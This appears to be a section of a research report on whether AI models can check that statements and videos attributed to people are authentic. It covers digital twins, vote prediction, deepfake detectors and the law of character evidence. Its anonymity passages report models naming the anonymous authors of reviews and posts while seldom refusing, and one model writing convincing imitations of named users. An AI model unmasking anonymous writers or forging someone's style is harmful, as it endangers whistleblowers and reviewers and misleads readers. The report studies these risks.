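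Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) make the same point about averages in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*. Randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave the group average unchanged but remove any information about which participant gave which answer. In the behavioural studies they re-examined, twins could reproduce an experiment's average effect while providing little information about which individuals differed from it.

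The largest test of digital twins found both good accuracy and weak correlation. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited Toubia and colleagues' volunteers back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. They compared 1,784 people with their twins on 164 outcomes, and also tried giving the model less information:

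| What the model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the model hundreds of personal answers instead of nothing raised accuracy by only 0.014. The correlation more than doubled but was still low, about the same as that between people's height and their intelligence. The twins' answers were closer to the generic model's than to those of the people they were imitating, and they varied less than the people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Other models and settings gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.232 at best.

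On one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, the full set of personal answers made the twins much better at ranking people (the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555) but only slightly better at predicting their actual answers (accuracy rose from 0.892 to 0.907).

Some of the weaknesses matter particularly for plausibility judgements. Correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable than the others. Users are likely to ask whether a politician really said or did something on those subjects. Accuracy was also lower for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. Park and colleagues' results are more encouraging on this point. Adding interviews and survey answers shrank the accuracy gap between ideological groups from 7.9 percentage points to 5.2, which was no larger than the gap in how consistently the groups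 answered.

Kinzinger and Hartmann report the most encouraging correlation. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, and tested them on 183 held-back questions. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.59. The panel asks each person hundreds of questions about work, family, money and opinions, so many of the held-back questions were probably closely related to ones the model had seen. Peng and colleagues mostly asked about new situations. A plausibility judgement can resemble either test. A senator has often said things that bear on whether she would oppose a tax rise, but probably not on whether she would leak a colleague's medical records.

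*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict people's questionnaire answers from their ordinary writing, which is closer to what a chatbot learns about people. Four older models, including GPT-4, read the Facebook posts of 125 people and filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each of them. On openness, a trait scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a general population, so GPT-4 seemed to have extracted some useful information from the posts.

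But two of the other models had an average error of 0.47 without reading any posts. The sample's median openness was 4.25, so a model that tended to give high scores would do well on most of these people by luck. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of the users and 0.4 for the middle half, but about 1.1 for the least open quarter, which was worse than drawing scores at random. Its low average error is therefore very little evidence that it could describe someone unusual.

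### Votes in the European Parliament

Most of the volunteers in these studies were unknown to the models. The nearest test on named public figures is *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025), which asked open models to predict 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 important proposals in 2024. The best model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, received each member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group, along with speeches about the proposal with the speakers' names and parties removed. It then predicted whether the member voted for, voted against or abstained.

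Its weighted F1 score was 0.793, which doesn't mean that 79.3% of its predictions were right. F1 combines two measures. For votes against a proposal, precision is the share of the model's "against" predictions that were correct, and recall is the share of the real votes against that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The weighted score averages the F1 scores for the three kinds of vote, giving more weight to the more common kinds. About 77% of the real votes were in favour. A program that always predicted "for" would have a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1 on those votes, so its F1 for them would be 0.87. It would score zero on the other two kinds, so its weighted score would be about 0.77 × 0.87, or 0.67. Kreutner and colleagues put this baseline at 0.666. The best model's score of 0.793 was clearly higher, but a program could get a large part of that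 score without using any information about the voters.

Most of the rest came from party membership. In a separate test with a smaller Llama model, the name alone gave 0.681, barely above the baseline. Adding the national party raised the score to 0.722, and adding everything else raised it only to 0.728. When the model had only members' names, its written reasoning gave the correct European group at least once for 150 of the 653 members who belonged to one. Even for these 150, its predictions were better with all the personal details than with the name alone.

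Party-line votes are easy to predict because knowing the party's position is enough to predict many members' votes. Votes against the party are harder to predict, and users are likely to ask about them. If a member follows her party 95% of the time, a model that always predicts the party line will be right about 95% of her votes but wrong every time she rebels. In the centre-left and progressive groups, the best model usually predicted the group's position correctly, so most of its mistakes concerned members who had broken with the group. It also almost never predicted an abstention, which can let a member avoid choosing between her national party and her European group when they disagree.

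For groups at the edges of the political spectrum, the model often got the group's position wrong too. When the researchers replaced the speeches with invented ones that took the opposite side, the model changed its predicted votes for far-left and far-right members much more often than for centrists.

Kreutner and colleagues also noticed that some of the models' written reasoning drew on real details of a politician's life and sounded plausible while arguing for a vote the politician hadn't cast. A user who read such an explanation beside a false denial would have good reason to find it convincing.

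### How consistent people are

Better models can't fix all of this, because people's behaviour also varies from one situation to another. *‘…What God and the Angels Know of us?’*, an article on how judges work out the wishes of patients who can't communicate, describes a 1920s study in which psychologists gave about 8,000 schoolchildren several chances to cheat. Children who readily inflated their scores on a written test didn't reliably cheat on a puzzle, so judging a child dishonest from the test would have been a poor way to predict what the child did next.

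In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that this was normal. According to *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter from a textbook by the psychologist David Funder, Mischel claimed that the correlation between a personality trait and behaviour, or between behaviour in two situations, seldom exceeded about 0.30. Richard Nisbett later raised the limit to 0.40. Critics of personality tests concluded that situations matter much more than character.

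Funder disagrees, partly because situations don't predict behaviour much better than personality traits do. When he and Daniel Ozer converted the results of famous experiments on obedience and on helping strangers into correlations, they got about 0.40 or less. A later review found that the average effect of a situation in social psychology experiments was 0.21. People can also change their behaviour between situations and still rank the same relative to each other. Nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue, but the most talkative person at the party will probably be the most talkative in the queue too.

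Seymour Epstein's reply, published in 1979, was that researchers had been trying to predict the wrong thing. Someone's behaviour on one occasion depends on mood, company and chance. Over many occasions these influences tend to cancel out, and the person's average becomes stable. The standard Spearman–Brown formula shows how large the effect can be. If behaviour on any two occasions correlates at 0.30, then:

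| Past occasions observed | Correlation of their average with one new occasion | Correlation with the average of the same number of new occasions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.98 |

If people's behavior on one occasion correlates at 0.30 with their behavior on another, 100 observations of someone are enough to predict their future average almost perfectly. But even with unlimited observations, the correlation with their behavior on a single new occasion would reach only 0.55, the square root of 0.30. Both sides of the debate can therefore be right, because character is a good guide to how someone will behave over a year but a much weaker guide to whether they did one particular thing.

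More recent data from daily life suggest that behaviour is somewhat more consistent than Mischel's figure implies, though far from fixed. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, stable differences between people accounted for 48% of the variation in extraverted behaviour and 58% of the variation in agreeable behaviour. The rest was variation within the same people from one occasion to another. *How Stable, Really?* cites William Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher's finding that a typical person regularly shows most levels of most traits. A recording of a usually quiet person being loud could therefore easily be genuine.

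People may also be consistent in ways that a general description misses. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* reviews studies of students in which people's individual patterns across situations explained as much of the variation as overall differences between people did. One person might be pleasant in a quarrel and unpleasant in a board game, while a friend is the reverse. Mischel later wrote that researchers had spent years looking for the coherence of personality in the wrong places because they expected people to keep the same rank relative to others in every situation. This is a practical problem for a chatbot because most text about a politician describes speeches, interviews and votes, which may be a poor guide to how she treats her staff.

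### How much "out of character" should count

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance (a measure of how much people's answers differ) that a prediction can explain. Peng and colleagues' correlation of about 0.20 explains about 4% (0.20 × 0.20), and Kinzinger and Hartmann's best result, 0.59, explains about 35%.

In Funder's textbook, a correlation of 0.40 corresponds to correct predictions 70% of the time when guessing would be right half the time. By the same conversion, a correlation of 0.20 gives correct predictions 60% of the time. That advantage might help an employer choosing among hundreds of applicants, but it is very little evidence for deciding whether one person did a particular thing.

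The odds formula shows how little such a prediction changes the probability. Suppose half of all politicians in some situation would break a promise, and a model predicts who will with 60% accuracy. It will predict "she wouldn't do that" for about 40% of those who broke the promise and 60% of those who kept it. That prediction has a likelihood ratio of 40/60, or 0.67, so it lowers the probability that a particular politician broke the promise from 50% to 40%. An anonymous clip with a likelihood ratio of 3 would more than offset this, raising the probability to 67%.

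A confident verdict about a rare act can look better than it is. Suppose 1% of people commit an offence, and a model's predictions correlate at 0.20 with people's tendency to commit it. If both follow a bell curve, the rate is about 0.9% among people with an average prediction, 0.5% among those whose prediction is one standard deviation below average, and 1.5% among those one standard deviation above. A model that said none of them had committed the offence would nearly always be right, but almost entirely because the offence is rare, with very little contribution from information about each person.

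The figure of 0.20 comes from ordinary people answering new questions, so it doesn't apply to everything a chatbot might say about a famous person. If a senator has voted the same way on gun control forty times, a report that she has switched sides deserves doubt until someone checks the roll call, because she cast all those votes in much the same situation. A model has less basis for doubting a report that she screamed at a waiter, because it may have been trained on thousands of pages about her without learning how she behaves in restaurants.

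## Recognising a person by writing style or mannerisms

The way someone moves, speaks or writes can be much better evidence that a video or text is authentic than a judgment about what they would probably do. A senator's voting record is little help in predicting how she treats waiters, but a video of her contains thousands of small movements and sounds that an impostor would have to copy. Researchers have built detectors that learn one politician's mannerisms from video, and have recently shown that general-purpose language models can often name the author of an unsigned text.

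### A detector for Volodymyr Zelensky

In March 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky admitting defeat and surrendering. It spread on social media and ran briefly on Ukrainian television. The hoax soon failed because the picture and sound were crude and Zelensky had warned people to expect such a video.

Boháček and Farid (2022), in *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms*, built a detector that could cope with better forgeries. They downloaded 506 minutes of authentic video of Zelensky in four settings: public addresses, press briefings, a bunker and an armchair. Software then tracked 40 features over time:

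- Face (20 features): the strength of 16 facial movements, such as raising the inner brow, along with two directions of head rotation and the width and height of the mouth.
- Gesture (12 features): the horizontal and vertical positions of both shoulders, elbows and wrists.
- Voice (8 features): numbers that summarise how the sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies.

The detector uses the correlations between these features, meaning how closely each pair rises and falls together over a ten-second clip. Forty features make 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, so each clip has 780 correlations. The most distinctive pair was Zelensky's right elbow and right shoulder, because he tends to gesture with his left arm and let the right one hang. Another came from his slightly lopsided smile, in which the right side of his mouth turns up and the left side turns down.

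A one-class classifier, a program that learns from examples of only one kind, learned what these correlations look like in genuine clips. It then rejected clips that were too different. Because it learned only from real footage, it didn't depend on the flaws of any particular forgery tool. Boháček and Farid set its strictness by choosing what share of genuine clips it should accept. With that share at 99%, it correctly rejected the following shares of clips that weren't genuine footage of Zelensky:

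| Features used | Other world leaders | Lip-sync deepfakes | The surrender deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 93.5% | 16.7% | 86.2% |
| Gesture | 61.0% | 8.3% | 24.4% |
| Voice | 41.3% | 34.6% | 99.7% |
| Face and gesture | 100% | 95.1% | 100% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (2025) explains that in a lip-sync deepfake, the forger changes only the mouth region to fit a new voice track. The rest of the face and the body are still Zelensky's, which is probably why the face or gestures alone were so little help in detecting the fakes. The combined detector could also check whether the mouth and voice matched the gestures.

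The perfect scores come from very few forgeries. Boháček and Farid had two minutes of lip-sync deepfakes they had commissioned and one minute of the surrender video. The other clips showed real people who weren't Zelensky, including Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin. These clips are reasonable substitutes for a deepfake in which an actor's movements drive Zelensky's face, but less so for other kinds of forgery.

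Three minutes of video contain only 18 non-overlapping ten-second clips. Even if the clips were independent, a method that caught all 18 could still miss about 15% of such fakes. On that cautious assumption, a clip that passes has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.15, or 6.6, which raises the probability that it is genuine from 50% to 87%. A clip that fails has a ratio of 0.01/0.85, which lowers the probability from 50% to about 1%. Both results are far more informative than a weak prediction about whether a politician would break a promise, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.67.

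The test on genuine clips was also easier than real use would be. The researchers cut the 506 minutes into 157,746 clips, so a new clip began about every fifth of a second. They then divided the clips at random between training and testing, so almost every test clip must have shared most of its footage with a training clip. The detector could reject well over 1% of clips from a new speech, especially one in an unfamiliar setting. An earlier version of the work, *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (Boháček and Farid, 2022), points out that a leader may be more formal in a public address than in an unscripted interview. If Zelensky were injured and spoke from a hospital bed, the detector might wrongly reject the video, and a chatbot that relied on the detector would wrongly deny that the video was genuine.

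The detector has no information about the meaning of Zelensky's words, so it doesn't judge whether he would say them. It should reject a deepfake of him thanking his allies as readily as one of him surrendering, and it should accept a genuine video of him surrendering, however unlikely that seemed. This makes it useful when a plausibility judgement is most likely to mislead. It can't tell whether he is being honest, which is a question of credibility.

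This method also can't help most people. Boháček and Farid say they need at least eight hours of authentic video of each person, which is easy to find for a president but impossible for someone like Ahmed al Ahmed.

### How such detectors handle newer forgeries

In 2022, Boháček and Farid expected the combination of face and gesture to stay reliable "for at least a few years", partly because forgery software produced only one or a few frames at a time and so couldn't reproduce patterns that last several seconds. That limit no longer applies. Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI released in 2025, could make whole clips with sound, and its Cameo feature could put a particular person in them.

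Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik (2026), in *ExposeAnyone*, tested detectors on 12 real videos and 12 Sora 2 fakes of each of three people. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real video. Guessing would score 50%. POI-Forensics, a 2023 detector that compares a suspect video with genuine ones of the same person, scored 53%. The paper's own detector averaged 94%, ranging from 85% for one person to 100% for another.

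Their detector first learns from 445 hours of video how people's faces generally move when they speak. It then learns how one person's face moves, which takes about 15 minutes of computing for eight short videos. To check a suspect video, it tries to reconstruct the facial movements from the sound, once with the personal information and once without it:

score = error with the personal information / error without it

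If the video is genuine, knowing the person should make the reconstruction better, so the score should be low. Dividing by the second error matters because some speech is harder to reconstruct whoever is talking. Neither error alone could separate fakes from real videos. The method worked with far less footage than the Zelensky detector used, and the researchers tested it with as little as 15 seconds.

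Other recent detectors avoid training on the person at all. Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues (2026), in *CUPID*, note that a separate model for each person requires a lot of footage of that person. Their alternative is to learn from many people which features distinguish one face from another, and then compare a suspect video with genuine videos of the person it claims to show. *MOTIF* (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector of this kind on DeepSpeak, a collection that includes several newer kinds of forgery. The table gives AUC for the original videos and for heavily compressed copies, which imitate what happens when people share videos online:

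| Detector | Uses genuine videos of the person? | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| POI-Forensics | Yes | 62% | 59% |
| ID-Reveal | Yes | 73% | 67% |
| MOTIF | Yes | 89% | 78% |
| LipForensics | No | 94% | 59% |

LipForensics, which looks for signs of forgery in anyone's mouth movements, did best on clean video even though it used no information about the person. Compression removed most of its advantage, probably by erasing the fine traces that forgery software leaves. Information about the person survives compression better, which matters because a chatbot will usually receive video that has been compressed by passing through several social media accounts.

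MOTIF still scored only 64% on one older collection of lip-sync forgeries. The same experiments also raise doubts about how much such detectors depend on mannerisms. A version given only measurements of face shape averaged 90.4% across three collections, compared with 90.6% for a version also given expressions and head movements. The researchers suspect that their shape measurements accidentally captured some expression. But a detector that mostly recognises a face will be less useful when the forger alters a real video of the person.

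None of these comparisons included the Zelensky detector, which Boháček and Farid chose not to release publicly because forgers could use it to improve their work. Its accuracy against forgeries from 2025 and 2026 is therefore unknown, and its perfect score from 2022 isn't a reliable estimate of how well it would do now.

### Naming an author from one text

People have habits in their writing too, and language models are trained on a great deal of writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who had written it. The models had no web search, no list of candidates and no other writing samples to compare it with. They had to name someone even when unsure, and give their evidence and a confidence level.

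A model might identify a text's author just because its training data included a page showing the text beside the author's name. To prevent this, the researchers used 18,677 texts that were either private or recent. The largest set contained 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names. Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers, had access because he had helped run the conference, and he ran that part of the experiment himself so that his colleagues never saw the reviews. The recent texts all appeared after 22 September 2026, later than the training data of every model tested.

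The researchers removed bylines, usernames and links to personal pages. They also avoided ordinary chat apps, which may pass the account holder's details to the model. In an early trial, one app had quoted the user's email address when naming the user as the author of a text.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did best on every set. Claude Opus 5.5 had come out less than two months earlier:

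| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 correct | Opus 5.5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous ICML reviews | 15,136 | 55% | 49% |
| Private reviews by six researchers | 398 | 56% | 41% |
| Signed reviews in open journals | 1,559 | 21% | 15% |
| Papers about language processing | 120 | 46% | 35% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32% | 20% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31% | 17% |

For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct. The low result for journal reviews is partly due to AI-written text. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, labelled about half of those reviews as AI-generated, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5% of them, compared with 39% of the rest.

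The models didn't rely on style alone. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of journal reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, but in 17% of the others. In a smaller test, Opus 5.5 received five keywords about a paper's topic and named two researchers who worked on it, and one of the two was an author of the paper 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, the figure rose to 53%. When the model read the full text and tried to name the author, it succeeded 76% of the time. Much of what looks like recognising someone's prose may therefore be knowing who works on which topics. Fable 5.2 recognised a new short story by Joyce Carol Oates with 93% confidence because of its clipped sentences combined with its menacing subject.

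### Familiar authors are much easier to name

Models recall facts about rarely mentioned people badly, and the same is true of their writing. Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit rose steeply with the number of posts and comments an account had made in the same forum over a year:

| Posts and comments in a year | Comments tested | Author named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% |
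| 51–200 | 254 | 33% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% |

The pattern was the same for fiction. Fable 5.2 named the author of 4% of stories by writers with no profile on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, and 50% of stories by writers with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings. It named every author with more than 10,000 ratings. The trend is clear, although some of these groups are small (the 4% is three stories out of 71).

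A model's own familiarity ratings can also predict whom it will recognise. Desai and colleagues gave models only a name or username and asked them to rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly named the ICML reviewers it rated 3 in 76% of cases, and never named those it rated 0. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings predicted its success at identifying users better than the accounts' activity did. A chatbot could use such a rating to decide whether its opinion about someone's writing is worth giving.

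More reasoning helps most with people who are slightly familiar to a model. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. Its accuracy for very familiar accounts stayed at almost 90%.

Fable 5.2's stated confidence also helped show which answers were likely to be right, though it was too low on average. On the recent texts its confidence averaged 17%, but 27% of its answers were correct. It reported at least 25% confidence in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. With about 3,100 recent texts, that still leaves roughly 100 wrong names among these more confident answers. If an employer were looking for the author of an anonymous complaint, each mistake could point to an innocent employee.

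Repeating the question is a partial check on the model's answer. When Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 about each Reddit comment five times, it was right every time for 93% of comments by the users most familiar to it and 0.4% of comments by users completely unfamiliar to it. When its answer changed, it was usually from one wrong name to another, so anyone who gets several different names has reason to distrust all of them.

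### Naming an author is not the same as checking one

When someone asks whether a politician really wrote a post, the model only has to judge whether the post came from that politician, not find the author among millions of people. If it tries to do this by naming the likeliest author, and names somebody else or nobody, what that result shows depends on how familiar the politician is.

If a model never credits people with texts that somebody else wrote, the likelihood ratio of a failure is the share of the claimed author's genuine texts that it misses. From even odds, Fable 5.2's results give:

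| Claimed author | Genuine texts recognised | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Probability of authenticity after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit user with no recent activity | 2% | 0.98 | 49% |
| Story writer with no Goodreads profile | 4% | 0.96 | 49% |
| Reddit user with 1–50 posts | 13% | 0.87 | 47% |
| Reddit user with more than 500 posts | 69% | 0.31 | 24% |

A failure to recognise the inactive user is almost no evidence of forgery, and a chatbot that treated it as such would wrongly reject nearly everything that less-documented people write. A failure to recognise the very active user is evidence of forgery, but there is still roughly a one in four chance that the text is genuine.

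Short quotations are probably harder still. The Reddit comments in the experiment each had at least 200 words, whereas a startling remark by a politician may be a single sentence. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of only 14% of stories under 500 words, compared with 43% of those over 4,000. Length may partly explain why strong models in Berman and colleagues' test identified only about a quarter of quotations.

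A mismatch in style can also have an innocent explanation. Staff write many of a politician's posts and speeches, and increasingly use AI to do it. So a statement can be authentic, meaning it came from the politician's office with her approval, even if she wrote none of it.

A fairer test would give the model several texts that the person certainly wrote and ask whether a new text matches them. This would resemble the video detectors that compare a suspect clip with genuine ones, and it would depend less on what the model had learned in training. Desai and colleagues deliberately gave their models no such samples, so their results don't show how well this approach would work.

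### The same knowledge helps forgers

A positive match is weaker evidence than it looks when somebody is trying to imitate the author. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write two Reddit comments in the style of each of 565 accounts, giving it only the username and the forum. They then asked Opus 5.5, separately, who had written each comment. The table shows how often it named the target for at least one of the two:

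| Type of account | Accounts | Opus 5.5 fooled at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, and recognised from real comments | 166 | 45% |
| Familiar, but not recognised | 219 | 4% |
| Unfamiliar, but recognised | 31 | 16% |
| Unfamiliar and not recognised | 149 | 0% |

A model can therefore best imitate the people whose writing it can best authenticate. However, Opus 5.5 both wrote and judged the comments, so it may have included clues that only it would detect. Nobody checked whether human readers or a different model would have believed the imitations.

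A determined forger with access to the model could generate dozens of drafts instead of two, submit each to the model, and post only one that it attributed to the target. All his forgeries would then pass, compared with perhaps 69% of a very active user's genuine comments. The likelihood ratio for a genuine comment over a forgery would be 0.69/1, so a match would be slight evidence of forgery and would lower the probability that a comment was genuine from 50% to 41%.

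Detectors of forged video have a similar problem. Shiohara and colleagues built theirs from a model that generates facial expressions, which they adapted to predict how each person's face moves. Someone could presumably use such a model to make a forgery more lifelike.

Checking whether AI wrote a text may catch some imitations without any knowledge of the supposed author. Across 24 collections of essays, reviews, news and fiction, Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. But an imitation of a particular person may be harder to detect than an ordinary AI-written essay. The check also can't identify a human impersonator, or settle whether a politician's posts are authentic if her staff use AI to write them.

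### Losing anonymity

Correctly identifying an anonymous writer can cause harm. Some whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse write anonymously because being identified would put them in danger. Others need anonymity to do a job honestly. A junior researcher who reviews a famous professor's paper may be less willing to criticise it if the professor can paste the review into a chatbot and find out who wrote it.

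The models rarely refused to help. Even Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which refused most often, did so on fewer than 2% of the texts. The refusal rate seems to be a choice that developers could change. When the researchers asked Fable 5.2 about 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it gave no answer for 323 of them, compared with 14 through the standard interface for developers. Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing.

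Authors can only partly disguise their writing. The researchers had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the author's style less recognisable while keeping the meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, and from 41% to about 15% on the private reviews. On papers it fell only from 35% to 31%, probably because the topic and arguments still revealed the authors. Rewriting also did little to hide famous writers. Of 34 stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 knew very well, it attributed 32 correctly before the rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

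Deleting old posts doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them, whatever rights data-protection law gives people over the posts. Nobody can remove one person's habits from copies of an open model that others have downloaded. Deletion might keep the posts out of future models, unless someone else has saved them. A writer who wants to be anonymous in future could avoid building up a large body of signed or pseudonymous work, but it is too late for anyone who has posted for years to do this.

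Prolific writers are most at risk of being identified when they write anonymously, though these systems can also help them prove that a text is theirs. People with little published writing get no such help, but they can still write anonymously with some safety. As models improve, they will recognise more people's writing, and Fable 5.2 already identifies the writers of almost twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5 does.

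### Provenance credentials

Provenance credentials can help establish that a file is authentic without a model of how the person writes or behaves. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which companies including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC founded in 2021. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a record of how it made or changed a file. The record includes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and the camera or program signs the record with a secret digital key. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check the signature to confirm that the file hasn't changed since signing.

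Signed footage can be checked equally well whether it shows a shopkeeper or a president. If a bystander's phone at Bondi Beach had signed its videos, the signature could have shown that the footage of Ahmed came from a real camera that evening, without any system needing to know who he was. Watermarks, like the one Gemini detected in the fake picture of Arsen Ostrovsky, can also be checked without knowing who is pictured.

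The main weakness is that most files have no credentials. Many cameras don't create them, social media platforms often strip them out, and screenshots don't keep them. Suppose 10% of genuine videos reach a chatbot with their credentials intact and no forgeries do. Missing credentials would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.9 and would lower the probability that a video is genuine from 50% to only 47%. The 10% is invented, but the ratio will stay close to 1 as long as credentials are rare. A chatbot that treated missing credentials as suspicious would penalise people with cheaper phones. The standard allows publishers to add a watermark that helps to recover a lost record, but this works only if somebody has stored the record elsewhere.

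Valid credentials don't prove that a scene is real, either. Someone can photograph a deepfake on a screen, and the camera will correctly record that it took the picture. In 2025, a photographer also got a Nikon camera to sign an image it hadn't taken, and Nikon then suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates. A signed record of time, place and device could also expose a whistleblower, even though the standard doesn't require the person's name.

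Digital credentials help least with quotations, because copying a sentence into a post doesn't copy the signature. But a politician's office can publish a digitally signed recording of the whole speech, and a chatbot can then look for the sentence in it without knowing how she usually talks.

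## How courts and Wikipedia limit arguments from character

Few recordings carry a signature that anyone can check, so a chatbot will often have to judge a claim about someone without one. The person's character may then be the easiest evidence to find. Courts have faced this problem for centuries. A juror who hears that a defendant has stolen before will find it easier to believe that he stole this time. American judges usually keep the earlier theft from the jury, although they accept that it is relevant. English judges let in more of this evidence. Wikipedia's editors instead use character to decide how good the sources for a claim need to be.

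### What American juries may not hear

Rule 404 of the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) prohibits using a person's character to prove that they acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. It also prohibits using someone's other crimes to show that they have a bad character and therefore committed the crime on trial. The court may still admit evidence of those other crimes to prove something else, such as a motive, a plan or the identity of the culprit.

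Suppose prosecutors charge Nora, a bookkeeper, with taking $5,000 from a charity's safe one Friday evening. Three years earlier, she stole from another employer.

| What a lawyer wants to tell the jury | May the jury hear it? |
|---|---|
| Nora has stolen before, so she is the kind of person who steals | No (Rule 404) |
| She opened the earlier safe with an unusual homemade tool, and this thief used an identical one | Probably, to show identity (Rule 404) |
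| Her friends consider her honest | Yes, if Nora chooses to call them (Rule 404) |
| Those friends may not have heard about the earlier theft | Yes, to test how well they know her (Rule 405) |
| She leaves at 5:30 every Friday to catch the same train | Probably, as a habit (Rule 406) |
| Nora, who has testified, is known as a liar | Yes, but only on whether to believe her testimony (Rule 608) |

The court can admit the tool as evidence because the argument doesn't depend on Nora being dishonest. Few people could have made the tool, and that would be true even if she had first used it for honest work. The judge can still exclude it under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Since December 2020, prosecutors have also had to tell the defence in writing, normally before the trial, the permitted purpose for which they are offering such evidence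 and their reasoning.

If the charity sued Nora for the money, she couldn't call her friends to vouch for her. Only criminal defendants can do that, under what lawyers call the "mercy rule". The committee that amended Rule 404 in 2006 explained that a defendant whose liberty is at stake may need a counterweight to the government's investigators and prosecutors.

Rule 608 lets either side attack a witness's credibility with testimony about the witness's reputation for lying, and the other side may then answer with evidence of truthfulness. American law therefore lets jurors consider character when they decide whether to believe Nora's testimony, but mostly not when they decide whether she opened the safe.

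Courts treat habit differently from character because habit predicts what a person does on a single occasion much better. A legal textbook quoted in the notes to Rule 406 defines a habit as a regular response to a repeated, specific situation, such as always going down a particular staircase two steps at a time. Being careful is a character trait because it covers everything from driving to family life. This distinction fits the psychologists' finding that people behave more consistently when the situation stays the same.

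Judges apply the definition strictly. In *Levin v. United States* (1964), a man accused of theft by trickery offered evidence of his religious practice to show that he had been at home observing the Sabbath. The appeal court agreed with the trial judge's decision to exclude it, because religious observance is a choice and people don't make it with "invariable regularity". A senator's forty identical votes on gun control look more like a habit than her general reputation does, but each vote is also a choice, so the *Levin* judges might have rejected them as evidence too.

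The ban is weaker in practice than its wording suggests. According to *Character Assassination*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, many federal appeal courts have interpreted the permitted purposes broadly and admitted much evidence of defendants' earlier misconduct. Congress also created an explicit exception in the 1990s. In trials for sexual assault or child molestation, Rules 413 and 414 allow the jury to hear about the defendant's other such offences and treat them as evidence of a tendency to commit them.

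### Too persuasive, not irrelevant

Solomon Michelson admitted paying a federal revenue agent but said the agent had pressured him into it, so the verdict depended on which of the two men the jury believed. Five witnesses testified to his good reputation. The prosecutor asked four of them whether they had heard that police had arrested him 27 years earlier, in 1920, for receiving stolen goods. None had. Michelson appealed his conviction because of that question.

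In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court decided that the question was fair because Michelson had chosen to raise the subject of his reputation. Justice Robert Jackson also explained why prosecutors can't raise it first. Bad character is relevant, he wrote, but jurors give it too much weight, and may prejudge a man with a bad record and deny him a fair chance to answer the particular charge. Excluding it also avoids confusion and unfair surprise.

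Suppose the other evidence leaves the odds of guilt even, and an earlier theft has a likelihood ratio of 2. By the odds formula, a juror who weighed the theft correctly would put the probability of guilt at 67%. Jurors who treated the ratio as 10 would put it at 91%, which is further from 67% than the 50% they would have reached without hearing about the theft. Excluding the theft would therefore make verdicts more accurate if jurors overrated it that much, but less accurate if they overrated it only slightly.

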